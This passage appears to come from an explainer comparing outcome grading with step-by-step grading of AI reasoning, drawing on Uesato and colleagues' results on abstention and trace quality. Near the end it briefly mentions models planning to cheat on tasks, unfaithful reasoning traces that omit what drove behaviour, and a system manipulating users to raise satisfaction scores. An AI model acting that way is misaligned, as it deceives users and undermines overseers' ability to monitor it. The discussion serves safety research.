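Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome grading where there is a reliable and complete way to evaluate the result. If a model finds the factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying, and a flawed explanation would not make them wrong. An engineer can also judge a computer chip's layout by measuring its area and power consumption, without following the reasoning behind it. In such cases, insisting on sound steps would add work and might rule out good solutions that nobody yet understands.

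A model's reasoning steps matter more when nobody can check its answer independently. The derivation may be the main reason to believe the result, since the model's past successes are only indirect evidence. That evidence is weaker if the new problem is longer or less familiar than the old ones. In the salt-marsh experiment, faulty traces became common only on problems longer than the training problems. The caloric theory, too, was accurate for small temperature differences and increasingly wrong for large ones.

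Sound steps may also help people recognise which answers not to trust. Uesato and colleagues let their systems decline the 30 per cent of questions on which the reward model's confidence was lowest. This cut the rate of wrong answers about fivefold for the models trained on worked solutions (from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent in one case), but only about threefold for the model trained on final answers, whose steps were worse. The researchers suggest that a reward model's confidence can be more accurate when the steps are reliable, but they did not test this separately.

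In other cases people use the steps themselves. A pupil who learns from the face-mask solution gets the right answer but also picks up a false belief about days. A researcher may reuse an intermediate result from one calculation in another, as Carnot did with Delaroche and Bérard's specific heats. An error that made no difference in the first calculation may then matter a great deal in the second.

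Safety researchers also read traces for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a task. For this they need a faithful record of how the model reached its decision. Neither outcome grading nor step grading tests for that, because a trace could be a sound argument for the answer and still omit something that influenced the model's behaviour.

Mathematics suits outcome grading fairly well, because wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues expect grading by outcome and grading by steps to diverge more in other fields. For example, a system scored on how satisfied users say they are might raise its score by manipulating them. Because the manipulation would produce the higher score, training on results alone would reinforce it.
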